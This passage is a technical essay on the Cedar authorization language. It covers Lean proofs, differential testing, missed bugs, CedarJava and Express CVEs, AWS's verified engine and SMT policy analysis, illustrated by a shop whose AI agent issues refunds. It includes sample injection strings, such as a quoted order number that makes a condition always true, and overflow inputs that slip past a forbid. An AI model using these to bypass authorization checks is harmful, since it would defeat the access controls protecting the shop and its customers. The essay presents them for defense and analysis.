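- **`arithBoundsError`**: The result of a calculation does not fit in 64 bits.

The type checker cannot exclude these errors because they depend on data that exists only at run time. The accepted `forbid` policy above can still overflow if the fee is large enough, so the shop needs range checks on both arguments as well as the `has` test.

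The 2024 paper by Cutler and colleagues states the theorem slightly differently. It adds a fifth premise, that every entity the policy or request refers to exists, instead of permitting an error when an entity is missing. The printed statement does not mention overflow, so the Lean version is the better guide to what can go wrong.

For an agent, the premise that requests fit the schema matters most, because a language model fills in the arguments. Suppose the model sends an amount of 400 and a fee of `"5000"`, as text. The accepted forbid policy fails with an error because it adds a number to a string, so the authorizer ignores it. The permit policy checks only the amount and evaluates to true, so the authorizer returns Allow. If the refund tool then converts the text to a number, the customer receives 5,400 dollars. Validation soundness still holds, because the theorem covers only requests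 that fit the schema. In Cedar's formal model, ordinary functions check requests and entity stores against the schema, so an application can run these checks on every call instead of assuming that the data fits.

The schema can be wrong too. If someone at the shop declared `fee` as required, the validator would accept the original forbid, and the theorem would not cover any call without a fee. Cedar's security documentation makes users responsible for making sure the schema describes their data correctly.

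Validation soundness was the hardest of the seven to prove. The proof has to show, for every kind of expression in the language, that if the parts behave as their types specify, so does the whole. For `amount + fee`, for example, it assumes that each side yields a whole number or a permitted error and shows that the sum does too. It also has to show that an attribute on the capability list is present whenever the expression that added it is true. According to AWS, the proof took 18 person-days. Disselkoen and colleagues found three more bugs in the validator while attempting it.

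### From Dafny to Lean

The first proofs were in Dafny, which passes proof obligations to an SMT solver. This worked very well for the authorizer. Shah notes that Dafny could often prove a theorem once it was stated, with no proof text.

Dafny was less well suited to proving validation soundness. When a solver has to find the steps of a large proof itself, a small change to the model may make it take much longer or fail. The developers concluded that such a proof had to spell out its steps in detail to stay fast and easy to maintain, and a proof assistant is a more natural tool for writing proofs that way. The proposal to switch to one, dated 12 October 2023 in Cedar's design documents, also argued for moving early. The Dafny soundness proof was about 2,000 lines long, and the developers planned further theorems about the whole language, including one about partial evaluation. They accepted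 the proposal within two weeks and had to maintain both versions until they deprecated the Dafny one on 8 March 2024.

Shah compared the Dafny and Lean versions partway through the port. The Lean model of the evaluator and authorizer was 936 lines long, against 1,687 in Dafny, and the validator's model was 460 lines, against 1,109. Lean also needed 738 lines for basic data types that are built into Dafny. Checking took an average of 62 seconds in Lean and 115 in Dafny over five runs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Dafny because Shah's team simplified the validator's type system during the port, which accounts for some of the savings, and nobody had yet proved validation soundness in Lean.

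Later experience supports the decision more strongly. Cedar's developers also wanted to verify the translation of policies into formulas for an SMT solver. Torlak (2026) reports in *SymCert* that a first attempt in Dafny reached about 8,000 lines for only part of the language and was fragile and hard to maintain. Part of the trouble came from the structure of the proof rather than from Dafny, and Torlak later divided the proof into simpler theorems.

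### How large the proofs are

In 2024 the Lean model had 1,673 lines and the proofs had 5,714, about 3.4 lines of proof for each line of model. The validator's proofs took up 4,686 of the proof lines. The proofs for the evaluator and authorizer took only 347, so the guarantees people most often quote about Cedar, such as forbid overriding permit, were among the easiest to prove.

The formalization has grown a great deal since then. Torlak counts 2,239 lines of model and 21,747 lines of proof for SymCert, the verified framework for analysing policies with an SMT solver. Adding these to the 2024 figures gives more than 31,000 lines, though this total is rough because new language features have also enlarged the core. Support for dates and durations added 950 lines to the core's model and proofs and took 26 days, partly because the developers first had to resolve ambiguities in the written proposal.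 Entity tags, which attach key-value pairs to entities, added 367 lines and took one day.

Nobody has to read all these lines to check the proofs, because Lean's kernel checks each one, and the work can be repeated with independent checkers written by other people. Lean's public page *Test "cedar"* shows that at least six of these checkers accept the complete Cedar formalization, some in about ten seconds. A mistake in one checker is therefore unlikely to have let a false proof through. Someone still has to read the definitions and theorem statements, which are much shorter than the proofs, because no checker can tell whether a theorem states what its readers think it states.

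### No theorem refers to intent

The theorems about decisions hold for all policy sets, and therefore for bad ones. Consider a set that contains only this policy:

```
permit (principal, action, resource);
```

A policy set containing only an unconditional permit lets anyone do anything, yet Cedar's proved properties still hold. Forbid overrides permit because there are no forbids, every Allow has a permit that evaluated to true, and order cannot matter with only one policy. The policy is also valid under any sensible schema. Its type is `True` in every environment, and Cutler and colleagues mention a warning for such policies, but a shop may have a good reason to want one, and the validator cannot determine whether it does.

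The shop's first refund rule, which capped `amount` and ignored `fee`, is a more realistic case. Validation soundness guarantees that this policy never fails on a request and entity store that fit the schema, because it does no arithmetic and reads no optional argument. It is more reliable than the forbid the shop added later, but it allows a refund of 5,500 dollars.

The policies and the schema are the only things written by the shop's staff that enter these theorems. The schema records that `amount` and `fee` are whole numbers, but it cannot express the rule that their sum should stay within 500 dollars. That limit enters the theorems only if somebody writes it into a policy, and the theorems still hold if that person writes it incorrectly.

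## From the proved model to the running code

The theorems describe Lean functions, but customers run a Rust engine, which also contains optimisations and produces detailed error messages. In 2024, Disselkoen and colleagues counted 897 lines in the Lean model of the evaluator and authorizer, and 4,877 lines in the Rust code for the same components. The validator had 532 lines in Lean and 6,702 in Rust. The proof that a forbid overrides every permit applies to the Lean model and does not by itself establish anything about the Rust code.

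Cedar's developers connect the proved model to the separately written production code in Rust with tests that compare the two. They call this combination of proof and testing "verification-guided development".

Cedar's developers considered closing the gap between the model and the running code with a proof instead. Lean can compile to C, so they could have written a fast, complete engine in Lean, proved it equivalent to the model and deployed the C code. But few programmers know Lean, its libraries are limited, and anyone debugging a failure might have to trace generated C back to its Lean source. C also lacks Rust's memory protections, so a bug in the Lean compiler could have created a security hole. They could also have proved the Rust code correct directly with one of several verification tools, but in 2024 those tools could not handle much of Rust's standard library, and the developers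 expected to have to contort their code with each release to keep the proofs working.

### Generating a test

Differential random testing runs two implementations on the same random inputs and compares their outputs. Most of the difficulty is generating useful inputs. If a generator produced the policy, the entity store and the request independently, the policy would usually refer to teams that don't exist and attributes the request lacks. Both implementations would report the same errors, and the test would cover little besides error handling.

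Cedar's main generator therefore produces the parts in an order that makes them fit together. With the shop's names in place of random ones, one test might run like this:

1. The generator produces a schema in which users belong to teams and the action `refund` takes a whole-number `amount` and an optional `fee`.
2. It produces an entity store that fits the schema, with Maya in the returns team and that team in the support team.
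3. It produces a policy and a request that fit the schema, such as a forbid that tests `context.input has fee` and a refund request with an amount of 300.
4. The test program gives all of this to both the Lean model and the Rust engine, and reports a bug if their outputs differ.

The model is fast enough to use in millions of such tests. Its authorizer took a median of 6 microseconds per test input, compared with 10 for the Rust version.

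This type-directed generator produces mostly well-typed policies, so it rarely reaches the error-handling code, which decides whether Cedar skips a forbid. The developers therefore wrote another generator whose policies refer to real entities and attributes but may contain type errors, such as adding a number to a string. They kept both because the type-directed generator produced more complicated inputs and found bugs faster. They had hoped the new one would be enough, since their testing tool, cargo-fuzz, steers towards code that earlier inputs have not reached. A further test combines several policies without conditions to check how the authorizer weighs permits against forbids. It had found no bugs by 2024.

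Reaching every line of code turned out to be a weak goal. Even when the generated inputs did so, many still exercised error handling, and 35.5 percent of the conditions from the type-directed generator were just `true` or `false`. The developers added a generator that builds expressions of every type, such as strings and sets, and only 9.7 percent of its Boolean expressions were bare `true` or `false`.

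### Testing without a model

Cedar's parser, which turns a policy's text into the structure that the evaluator works on, has no Lean model. Lean had no library support for generating parsers, and the developers were unsure what they could usefully prove about one. They instead use property-based testing, which checks that a property of the code holds on random inputs. They generate a policy, print it as text, parse the text and check that the result matches the original policy.

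This round trip catches many faults, but it cannot catch a printer fault and a parser fault that cancel each other out. If the printer wrote `<` as `<=` and the parser read `<=` as `<`, every test would pass, but the shop's limit of "under 500" would mean something different from what its author typed.

The developers also tested validation soundness on the Rust code before they had finished proving it in Lean. They evaluated policies that the Rust validator had accepted and looked for type errors. This uncovered three bugs. In one, the validator mishandled certain `has` expressions, which the shop's forbid policy relies on.

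### Bugs found and bugs missed

By 2024, work on the proofs had uncovered 4 bugs, all in the validator, and testing had uncovered 21. Ten of the 21 were disagreements between the Lean model and the Rust code, eight were in the parser and the policy formatter, and three were violations of validation soundness. In a slightly earlier poster, Shah reported that differential testing had found 25 bugs, so the total depends somewhat on what is counted.

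A disagreement does not always mean that the Rust code is wrong. In one case the model rejected `::`, a valid IPv6 address. In another, the model and the code measured string length differently, because a string's length in bytes can differ from its length in visible characters. The developers concluded that the string-length feature would confuse users and dropped it. Differential testing also exposed a bug in an outside Rust package for parsing IP addresses, which the developers eventually replaced with their own parser.

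The developers run each test target for six hours a day on four virtual processors, for every supported version of Cedar. They don't explain why they chose six hours, but the tests reach little new code by the end of a run. They also save a small set of inputs from each version and rerun them whenever someone changes the code, which catches some bugs before the daily run would.

Disselkoen and colleagues also published a list of bugs that all this testing missed:

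| Bug | Why the tests missed it |
|---|---|
| The Rust evaluator implemented `in` incorrectly. | The generators never produced an input that triggered it. |
| The Rust evaluator accepted the text of an invalid decimal number. | A triggering input was too hard to generate. |
| The validator ran forever on certain inputs. | A triggering input was too hard to generate. |
| The parser crashed on some malformed policies and accepted others. | The generators did not systematically produce malformed policies. |
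| The parser for JSON schemas accepted unknown attributes. | No test used malformed schemas. |
| Filling in a policy template could crash on invalid input. | No test called that function. |
| Some valid policies could not be converted to JSON. | No test called that function. |
| The validator checked policies made from templates incorrectly. | No test called that function. |

The `in` bug matters most for the shop because its permit depends on `principal in Team::"support"`. Disselkoen and colleagues do not describe the inputs that triggered the bug, but an evaluator that gets group membership wrong can allow a request from someone outside the team or ignore a forbid against trainees. The theorems would still hold, because the Lean model had its own implementation of `in`.

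More testing would probably have found some of these bugs. If a fraction p of generated inputs triggers a bug, then n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is roughly e⁻ᵖⁿ. Suppose one input in a billion triggers it and the tests run ten million inputs a day. One day of testing has about a 1 percent chance of finding the bug, and a year of daily runs has about a 97 percent chance. Cedar's tests are not independent, because cargo-fuzz uses earlier inputs to generate new ones, so these figures only illustrate the scale.

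When no generator can produce a triggering input, p is zero and running more random tests does not help. This was the case for the template functions until somebody wrote tests for them. One test target feeds random bytes to the parser, but it had found nothing, presumably because random bytes rarely resemble a policy closely enough to get far into the parser. An attacker can also read Cedar's source code and construct an input that a random generator would almost never produce.

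The validator that ran forever, which came to light through the termination proof, is the best argument for combining the methods.

### Releases and advisories since 2024

Some later corrections changed the language itself. According to Cedar's release history, version 4.0 of September 2024 removed "unspecified entities", which allowed a request to leave out its principal or resource. Two of the four validator discrepancies had involved them. AWS's documentation for Verified Permissions lists other incompatible changes since Cedar 2 that fixed bugs and simplified the language, including a more precise validator and different behaviour for `isInRange`, which tests whether an internet address lies in a given range. The Rust code and the model had once differed on that function too. Because of incompatible changes like these, AWS could not migrate some customers' policies to Cedar 4.

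Four security advisories from 2026 concern software around the engine. Three are about CedarJava, a library that lets Java programs call the Rust engine.

CedarJava sends requests to the engine as JSON, a text format for structured data. In these requests, the special key `__entity` marks a reference to an entity rather than an ordinary record. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, CedarJava did not stop callers from using special keys such as `__entity` in ordinary records. Suppose the shop's gateway is a Java program that copies extra fields, including their names, from the complaint form into the context. A customer who names a field `__entity` could make the engine treat the form's data as a reference to, say, a manager. If a policy's condition uses that value, the decision may change, because the engine would be correctly evaluating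 a request that the shop didn't mean to send.

Another fault lay in a CedarJava function that converts a value into Cedar source text. As OSV's *CVE-2026-55773* (2026) explains, the function did not escape quotation marks. Suppose the shop creates a permit for each complaint, so that the agent can look up only the order that the customer complained about:

```
permit (
  principal in Team::"support",
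  action == Action::"lookup_order",
  resource
)
when { context.input.order == "A17" };
```

The shop's software inserts the order number that the customer typed. If the customer types `A17" || true || "`, the condition becomes:

```
context.input.order == "A17" || true || ""
```

This is true for every order, so the agent can look up all of them. An attacker could disable a `forbid` rule by adding `&& false`. Cedar's security documentation warns against building policies by joining strings and recommends templates. Still, developers who used the library's own conversion function could reasonably have expected it to handle quotation marks. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55773* (2026) dates the advisory to 19 June. CedarJava 4.9.0 fixed the problem, along with the confusion between records and entities.

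A third CedarJava bug was in the method for comparing two entity identifiers. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-55771*, the method returned false when it compared an identifier with itself and true when it compared one with null. This did not affect Cedar's decisions, because the Rust engine does not use the method, but an application that compares identifiers itself might.

The remaining advisory concerns a Cedar add-on for Express, a web server framework. The add-on maps each web request to a Cedar action and requests a decision from the engine. Suppose the shop lets only managers list all refunds, at `/refunds/`, while any support worker may open a single refund, at `/refunds/{id}`. Maya sends a request for `/refunds/?x=1`. Express ignores everything from the question mark on and prepares the full list. OSV's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026) explains that the add-on did not ignore that part, so it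 treated `?x=1` as a refund number and checked with Cedar whether Maya could open a single refund. Cedar would correctly return Allow, and Maya would get the managers' list.

Neither the Lean model nor the Rust evaluator was at fault in any of the four. All the faults were in code that has no model and that the 2024 differential tests did not cover. OSV rates three of the four 8.8 out of 10 for severity. This pattern is expected if the proofs and tests work, though an engine can also have bugs that nobody has reported. For the shop, the code that builds requests for Cedar therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as Cedar does.

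### Proving the production code

AWS took a different approach with the engine that controls access to its own cloud services. Customers of more than 200 services depend on it, and AWS calls it a billion times a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how AWS replaced the old Java engine with one written and proved in Dafny, the language Cedar's developers had used for their first proofs.

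The old engine had been running for about a decade, and customers relied on its exact behaviour, so the team had to work out a specification from its code and documentation. They made the specification executable, compared it with the old engine on generated inputs, and corrected 13 differences. They also proved 52 properties of the specification, including that a deny overrides any allow.

They then wrote a fast implementation in Dafny and proved that each part of it returns the same result as the specification on every input. Cedar has no such proof for its Rust code. Wildcard matching shows what the Dafny work involves. AWS policies can contain patterns such as `photo-*.jpg`, where the star stands for any text. For each star, the specification tries both matching nothing more and matching one more character. This is short and readable, but its running time can grow exponentially with the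 length of the input. The production version uses a loop whose running time grows only with the square of the length. It takes 220 lines of Dafny, 111 of which only help the verifier and are left out of the running program.

AWS runs Java, so a compiler has to translate the Dafny code. The standard Dafny compiler produced slow Java that was hard to read. The team wrote their own, which accepts only part of Dafny and translates it almost line by line, so that engineers who don't know Dafny can review the Java. They tested this compiler against the standard one on randomly generated programs, which exposed several bugs, but they did not prove it correct. The proofs also depend on 1,557 lines of assumptions about how Java's lists, strings and other library types behave.

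Throughout 2023 the new engine ran in shadow mode, processing real requests alongside the old engine while customers received only the old engine's answers. The team started with 0.1 percent of requests and worked up to all of them. They found seven mismatches, all caused by the specification. For example, it dropped milliseconds from dates to keep the proofs simple, which changed the decision in some cases. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, about 12 days of AWS traffic at a billion requests a second. AWS switched to the new engine in early 2024 and kept the old one running as a check for another month, finding no differences.

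The new engine is about three times as fast. The team can also rewrite part of it for speed and prove before deployment that its decisions stay the same. But the project took four years and required a new compiler. The proofs were also fragile, a problem Cedar's developers had met in Dafny too. Most changes to the code broke at least one proof, which delayed deployments by up to 14 days. The team reduced the number of fragile proof steps from 41 to 4 by spelling out more of the reasoning, and the proofs for one module grew from 300 lines to 1,100.

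Chakarov and colleagues claim higher assurance than Cedar has that the running code matches its specification, and the list of missed bugs supports them. A proof that the implementation and the specification agree on every input would have caught a wrong `in`. But the specification can also be wrong, as their seven mismatches show. They found those errors by comparing against an old engine on real traffic. Cedar was new, so its developers had no older engine to compare with and no production traffic to replay. They got ordinary Rust that any Rust programmer can maintain, and accepted some risk that it still differs from the model on a rare input. That seems a reasonable choice for a young language that changes every few months. Four years of work is easier to justify for an engine that decides a billion requests a second, where even an extremely rare input arrives every day.

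### What the shop still has to trust

Suppose the shop wants to rely on the theorem that a forbid always wins when Maya's agent requests a refund. The theorem reaches that refund only if several other things work:

- Lean's proof checker has to be right. Since independent checkers accept the same proofs, this is the safest assumption of all.
- The compilers have to be right. The differential tests run the Lean model as compiled C, so they compare Rust with the output of the Lean compiler and not with the definitions that people read. A fault in either compiler would probably show up as a disagreement, but only on inputs that the tests cover. Cedar's developers use only the safe subset of Rust, in which the compiler rules out memory errors.
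- The parser has to read each policy as its author wrote it, and only tests support this.
- The tests have to come close enough to the requests that the shop's agent will make. The published results also cover only the Rust engine. Cedar's project page lists a separate implementation in Go, and a gateway that uses it cannot rely on tests of the Rust code.
- The application has to ask Cedar the right question and obey the answer. Cedar's security documentation tells developers to put input data into a standard form before calling the engine, which would have prevented the confusion over `/refunds/?x=1`. It also warns against reusing identifiers. If Maya leaves and the shop gives the user name `maya` to a new employee in the warehouse, any old policy that permits something to `User::"maya"` now applies to the newcomer.

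## Proving statements about a policy set

Even if all of this works, the shop can still lose money, because the engine applies whatever rules the shop's staff wrote. Policy analysis checks those rules against a statement such as "the shop's policies never allow a refund with a delivery fee above 500 dollars". It either proves the statement for all possible requests or produces a request that breaks it.

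The shop's policies now look like this, with the forbid in the form that the validator accepts:

```
permit (
  principal in Team::"support",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
)
unless {
  context.input has fee &&
  context.input.amount + context.input.fee <= 500
};
```

Someone testing these policies by hand might try a fee of 501 with an amount of 0, a fee of 600 with an amount of 400, and a fee of 5,000 with an amount of 1. The authorizer denies all three requests, but the statement about fees is still false.

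### From policies to a formula

Cedar's symbolic compiler translates policies into input for an SMT solver. It works on one request environment at a time, so it treats refunds and order lookups separately. The refund environment specifies that the principal is a user, the action is `refund` and the resource is a gateway. The specific user and gateway, and the arguments the agent will supply, remain unknown.

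Cutler and colleagues represent the unknown parts of the request as constants whose values the solver may choose. The constant for `amount` has 64 bits, which gives it the same range as Cedar's integers. If the compiler used unbounded integers instead, the solver would never encounter an overflow. The optional `fee` is either `none`, if the call omitted it, or `some` number.

The entity store becomes a set of functions. One of them, which could be called `teams`, takes a user and returns all the teams above that user. It is an uninterpreted function, which means the solver can choose any outputs as long as equal inputs give equal outputs. The outputs the solver chooses for these functions define an entity store.

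The encoding has to represent errors because Cedar skips a policy that produces one. Every expression compiles to a term that is either `some` value or `none`, which stands for an error. If the sum of `amount` and `fee` doesn't fit in 64 bits, the sum is `none`, and so is the comparison that uses it. The policy set allows a request if at least one permit is `some true` and no forbid is `some true`. A forbid that evaluates to `none` therefore doesn't block the request, just as in the real authorizer.

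For the shop's policies, the condition for Allow simplifies to this:

```
Team::"support" is in teams(principal)
and amount < 500
and fee is not none
and (amount + fee overflows  or  amount + fee <= 500)
```

The first two lines come from the permit. The other two describe when the forbid is not `some true`. The forbid applies if the fee is missing, so the fee must be present, and the sum must either overflow or stay within the limit.

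### Teams above themselves

So far the solver may choose any entity store, including impossible ones. Cutler and colleagues give the example `Team::"A" in Team::"B" && Team::"B" in Team::"A"`. No real entity store can make this true, because parent links cannot form a cycle. But a solver free to choose the teams above each team would put A above B and B above A. Someone who asked whether a policy with this condition ever applies would then get the wrong answer, that it can.

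The direct remedy is to add two rules about teams. Acyclicity requires that no team is above itself, and transitivity requires that if B is above A, every team above B is also above A. Stated in full, both rules begin with "for every team", which logicians call a quantifier. Cedar identifies teams by strings, so there are infinitely many possible teams and a solver cannot check them one by one. According to Cutler and colleagues, the quantifiers make the problem undecidable, meaning no program can answer every such question correctly in finite time. In practice, a solver would time out or return "unknown" for some policies.

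Cedar's developers avoided the quantifiers by exploiting the language's lack of general loops. A policy can reach only a finite number of entities, and a program can list them from the policy's text. Cedar's Lean documentation calls this list the footprint. It contains the request's variables, the entities that the policy names, and any attributes or tags that hold an entity. For the shop's policies, the only members that matter to the team hierarchy are the principal and the support team. The compiler therefore needs to state the rules only for these two:

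- The support team is not above itself.
- If the support team is above the principal, then every team above the support team is also above the principal.

Neither statement contains a quantifier. The formula contains only fixed-width numbers, strings, finite sets, records and uninterpreted functions, and some procedures always reach an answer for the combination that Cedar uses. Cedar's designers kept the language small partly for this reason. A general loop over the items of an order, for example, could reach any number of entities, so no finite list would cover them.

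The solver can still return impossible data for entities outside the footprint. In an example by Torlak, an online learning platform has a policy about computer science courses, and the solver returns an entity store in which the category "All" is its own ancestor. The policy never mentions that category, so the error cannot affect the decision, but no application could have such a store. Torlak's software repairs the answer by keeping the ancestors that the solver chose for entities in the footprint and removing the ancestors of all others. It then reduces the solver's functions, which cover infinitely many possible entities, to a finite entity store. The result is an ordinary request and store on which anyone can run the authorizer.

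A decidable question can still take a long time to answer. Cedar's command-line tool in version 4.11.1 limits the solver cvc5 to 60 seconds when users supply their own copy, so they may occasionally get no answer.

### The five analyses

Torlak defines five analyses that an AWS service runs on Cedar policies. Each analysis uses the solver to search for a counterexample to a statement about the policies, and the statement is proved if none exists.

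| Analysis | Statement | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Denies all | The policy set denies every request. | a request that the set allows |
| Allows all | The policy set allows every request. | a request that the set denies |
| Implies | The second set allows every request that the first allows. | a request that the first set allows and the second denies |
| Equivalent | Both sets allow the same requests. | a request that one set allows and the other denies |
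| Disjoint | No request gets Allow from both sets. | a request that both sets allow |

"Every request" here covers every request in one request environment, combined with every entity store that fits the schema.

Running the implies analysis in both directions is enough to classify a change to a policy set. If each set implies the other, they are equivalent. If only the old set implies the new one, the new one is more permissive. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, which announced an open-source toolkit for these comparisons, lists the remaining categories as "less permissive" and "incomparable". Two sets are incomparable when each allows something that the other denies.

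AWS demonstrates this on a photo-sharing application. A single policy lets people view photos they own, and also any PNG or JPEG file that is not private. If a developer replaces it with a permit for owners, a permit for image files and a forbid for private files, the tool classifies the new set as less permissive, because the forbid overrides the owners' permit and people can no longer view their own private photos. Moving the privacy test into the permit for image files makes the two sets equivalent.

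Comparing forbids without their permits can mislead, because a policy set with no permits denies everything, so any two such sets are equivalent. Suppose someone at the shop raises the limit in the forbid from 500 to 5,000 and runs the equivalence analysis on only the old and new forbids. The result will be "equivalent", a behaviour that Cedar's documentation of the analysis interface describes. The alternatives are to compare complete policy sets, including permits, or to use the interface's separate checks for single policies, which compare when each policy's condition is true.

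### Two refunds with a fee above 500

None of the five analyses mentions fees. To ask about them, the shop can write a second policy set that allows exactly the refunds it's worried about:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
)
when { context.input has fee && context.input.fee > 500 };
```

Nobody would deploy this set. Its purpose is to describe refunds with a fee above 500, so that the disjoint analysis can search for a request that both it and the shop's policies allow. The solver receives the earlier formula with one more condition:

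```
Team::"support" is in teams(principal)
and amount < 500
and fee > 500
and (amount + fee overflows  or  amount + fee <= 500)
```

The solver can easily satisfy the team condition by creating a user in the support team. The last line leaves two cases for the numbers.

If the sum overflows, the amount must be positive, because the fee is positive and adding a negative number to a positive one can never overflow. The permit limits the amount to 499. If the amount is 1, only the largest possible fee makes the sum overflow. This is the refund of nine quintillion dollars from the earlier example. The forbid evaluates to `none`, and the authorizer returns Allow.

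With an amount of 2, the two largest fees work, and so on up to an amount of 499, which gives 1 + 2 + … + 499 = 124,750 combinations. The two arguments have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so a tester who drew both numbers at random would in practice never hit one of the 124,750.

If the sum does not overflow, it must be at most 500. The fee alone is above 500, so the amount must be negative. For example, an amount of −1,000 and a fee of 1,400 add up to 400. The permit applies because −1,000 is under 500. The forbid does not apply, so the authorizer returns Allow.

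Whether the negative amount matters to the shop depends on the refund tool. If the tool adds the two numbers, the customer receives 400 dollars, which is within the limit. If it pays the fee in one transaction and then fails to process the negative amount in another, the customer receives 1,400 dollars. The solver's counterexample disproves the statement about fees, but that statement only approximates what the shop wants.

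The solver returns one counterexample per run, so the shop may see either kind. If the shop fixes only the problem that counterexample reveals, it should run the analysis again.

### Bounding both arguments

The fix is to check the ranges of both arguments before adding them, as in the earlier `forbid`. The `unless` condition then requires, in this order, that the fee is present, the amount is between 0 and 500, the fee is between 0 and 500, and the sum of the two is at most 500.

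For the authorizer to allow a refund, this forbid must not be `some true`. That leaves two possibilities:

1. The `unless` condition is true. Then every part of it is true, including `context.input.fee <= 500`.
2. The `unless` condition is `none`. Only the addition can fail, and the evaluator reaches it only after `context.input.fee <= 500` has come out true.

Either way the fee is at most 500, which contradicts the requirement that it is above 500. The formula therefore has no solution, so the analysis reports that the two sets are disjoint. The proof covers all 2¹²⁸ combinations of arguments and every possible arrangement of users and teams.

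The test `context.input.fee <= 500` alone would have been enough to pass this check. The other bounds matter when both numbers are negative, because their sum can overflow too. The question about fees above 500 would not have revealed this.

A separate check in Cedar's interface does catch it. The check tests whether a policy produces an error on any well-formed input and, if so, returns an example. The forbid passes once all the bounds are in place. This check is worth running on any forbid that does arithmetic, whatever else the shop wants to prove, because it requires no second policy set.

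A probing policy that checks the total can miss an overflow. Suppose someone replaces its fee condition with `context.input has fee && context.input.amount + context.input.fee > 500` and runs the disjoint analysis on the unrepaired policies. The analysis would correctly report that no request gets Allow from both sets, but the unrepaired policies would still allow the refund of nine quintillion dollars. With an amount of 1 and the largest fee, the sum in the probing policy also overflows, so the probing policy fails and doesn't allow the request.

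The implies analysis avoids the trap. The shop writes a policy that permits refunds when `context.input has fee && context.input.amount + context.input.fee <= 500`, and checks whether this policy allows everything that the shop's real policies allow. On the overflowing request, the new permit errors and the result is Deny, while the real policies return Allow, so the solver can find the request as a counterexample. Writing a limit as a reference policy that describes what should be allowed is safer because an error in that policy results in Deny.

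### What SymCert proves

A mistake in the translation could make an analysis report a dangerous policy set as safe. In 2024 Cutler and colleagues had only a pen-and-paper proof that the translation was correct, and no method for turning a solver's answer back into a valid entity store. SymCert, Torlak's Lean framework, fills both gaps with machine-checked proofs.

Its central theorem states that the compiler and the evaluator agree on every well-typed expression and every well-formed input, including inputs on which the expression fails. For example, the evaluator returns true for the expression `context.input.amount < 500` when a request has an amount of 400. The compiler turns the same expression into a formula with an unknown for the amount, and replacing the unknown with 400 also gives true.

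Torlak derives the central theorem from two simpler properties. Interpretability means that filling in the 400 before compiling gives the same result as filling it in afterwards. Reducibility means that when every input is known before compiling, the compiler's output is already the evaluator's answer. Together they imply that compiling first and then filling in the 400 gives the evaluator's answer. Given these properties, the proof takes four lines of Lean. Most of the work went into showing that each of 42 basic operations has both. The proofs caught subtle bugs in error handling and in the code that simplifies formulas. Whether the analysis notices the shop's overflow depends on this same area.

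For the denies-all analysis, the final theorems are these:

- **Soundness**: If the analysis reports "proved", the authorizer denies every well-formed request and entity store that fits the schema.
- **Completeness**: If the analysis returns a counterexample, it is well formed and fits the schema, and the authorizer allows it.

Torlak also proved the corresponding pair for the other four analyses. Building the framework took 158 hours for the models and 505 hours for the proofs. Modelling and proving all five analyses then took one working day, with 39 lines of model and 512 lines of proof. When Cedar gained dates and durations, a developer new to Lean extended SymCert in eight days.

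### What the theorems assume

The theorems assume that the solver, cvc5, is correct. Torlak verified neither this large program nor the 566 lines of Lean that communicate with it. If the solver returns a wrong counterexample, anyone can run the authorizer on it and see that the decision is different, as the sample code that Cedar (2025) provides with its Rust library does. If the solver wrongly reports that a property is proved, there is no counterexample to check.

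They also assume that no entities are missing. Cedar's Lean documentation calls an input strongly well formed if every entity it refers to is in the store and the hierarchy has no cycles. Torlak explains that without this assumption, stores with missing entities would break nearly every interesting property. But real applications do sometimes leave entities out. Suppose the shop adds an attribute `frozen` to its gateway, so that it can stop all refunds in an emergency, along with this policy:

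```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { resource.frozen };
```

The analysis can prove that the shop's policies allow no refund while the gateway is frozen. If the application then forgets to include the gateway in the entity store, the forbid policy fails to evaluate and Cedar allows the refund. The proof is still correct because it did not cover that store.

A proof also covers only requests that fit the schema, so a proof about whole-number fees does not cover a fee that the model sends as text. The analysis covers only the policies it receives, and Cedar's command-line tool ignores templates, printing a warning when a policy set contains any. A shop that created a permit from a template for each customer complaint would need to analyse those permits some other way.

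AWS's production service doesn't run the Lean code. Its developers used the Lean version for a demonstration, then ported SymCert and the analyses to Rust. Daily differential random tests now check the port against the Lean version. According to Cedar's documentation for the Rust library, the library's core maps directly to the Lean model, which should make discrepancies easier to find. As with the Rust engine, only tests connect the port to the proofs. AWS claims more than the theorems establish when it writes that the analysis results "exactly match how your policies will behave in production", because the theorems relate one Lean program to another.

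### Speed and findings

Torlak tested a demonstration tool, built on the Lean analyses, with eight example applications that Cedar's developers had published. The tool checked whether any policy always allows or always denies, whether one policy implies another, and whether two are equivalent. The 1,527 queries took about 23 seconds on a quad-core Intel i5. In every application, the median time was less than 20 milliseconds to generate a query and less than 40 to solve it. In 2024, Cutler and colleagues measured an average of 75.1 milliseconds for encoding and solving together, on a different set of examples. Both speeds are fast enough to run the analyses whenever someone edits a policy. However, the applications had only 2 to 15 policies, so the figures do not show how the tool would perform on thousands.

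The tool reported possible mistakes in three of the eight applications, including the to-do-list example TinyTodo. It flagged redundant policies and policies shadowed by another policy that already allowed everything they allowed. These policies grant no extra access, but they can cause trouble later, when somebody deletes a permit to withdraw access and a forgotten second permit still grants it. Even people who know the language this well published examples with overlaps they hadn't noticed, although the applications are small demonstrations and some of the overlap may not have mattered to them.

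### Zelkova

AWS was analysing policies this way years before it had a tool for Cedar. Its earlier analyser, Zelkova, works on policies for IAM, AWS's own access-control system. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues introduced it in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018). Like Cedar's analyses, it translates policies into formulas and compares their behaviour. The problem it solves is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. Zelkova nevertheless runs a billion times a day, according to Torlak, to check who has access to AWS resources. The IAM language is simpler than Cedar, without nested expressions, entity stores or hierarchies, and much of the difficulty in analysing it comes from matching text patterns. Zelkova's encoding is sound but not complete, so it can raise false alarms, and its developers have not formally verified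 it. Torlak thinks SymCert's approach to verification would work for Zelkova too. Zelkova's long use is good evidence that SMT-based analysis is practical at scale, which the eight small Cedar examples could not show.

### Patterns and reference policies

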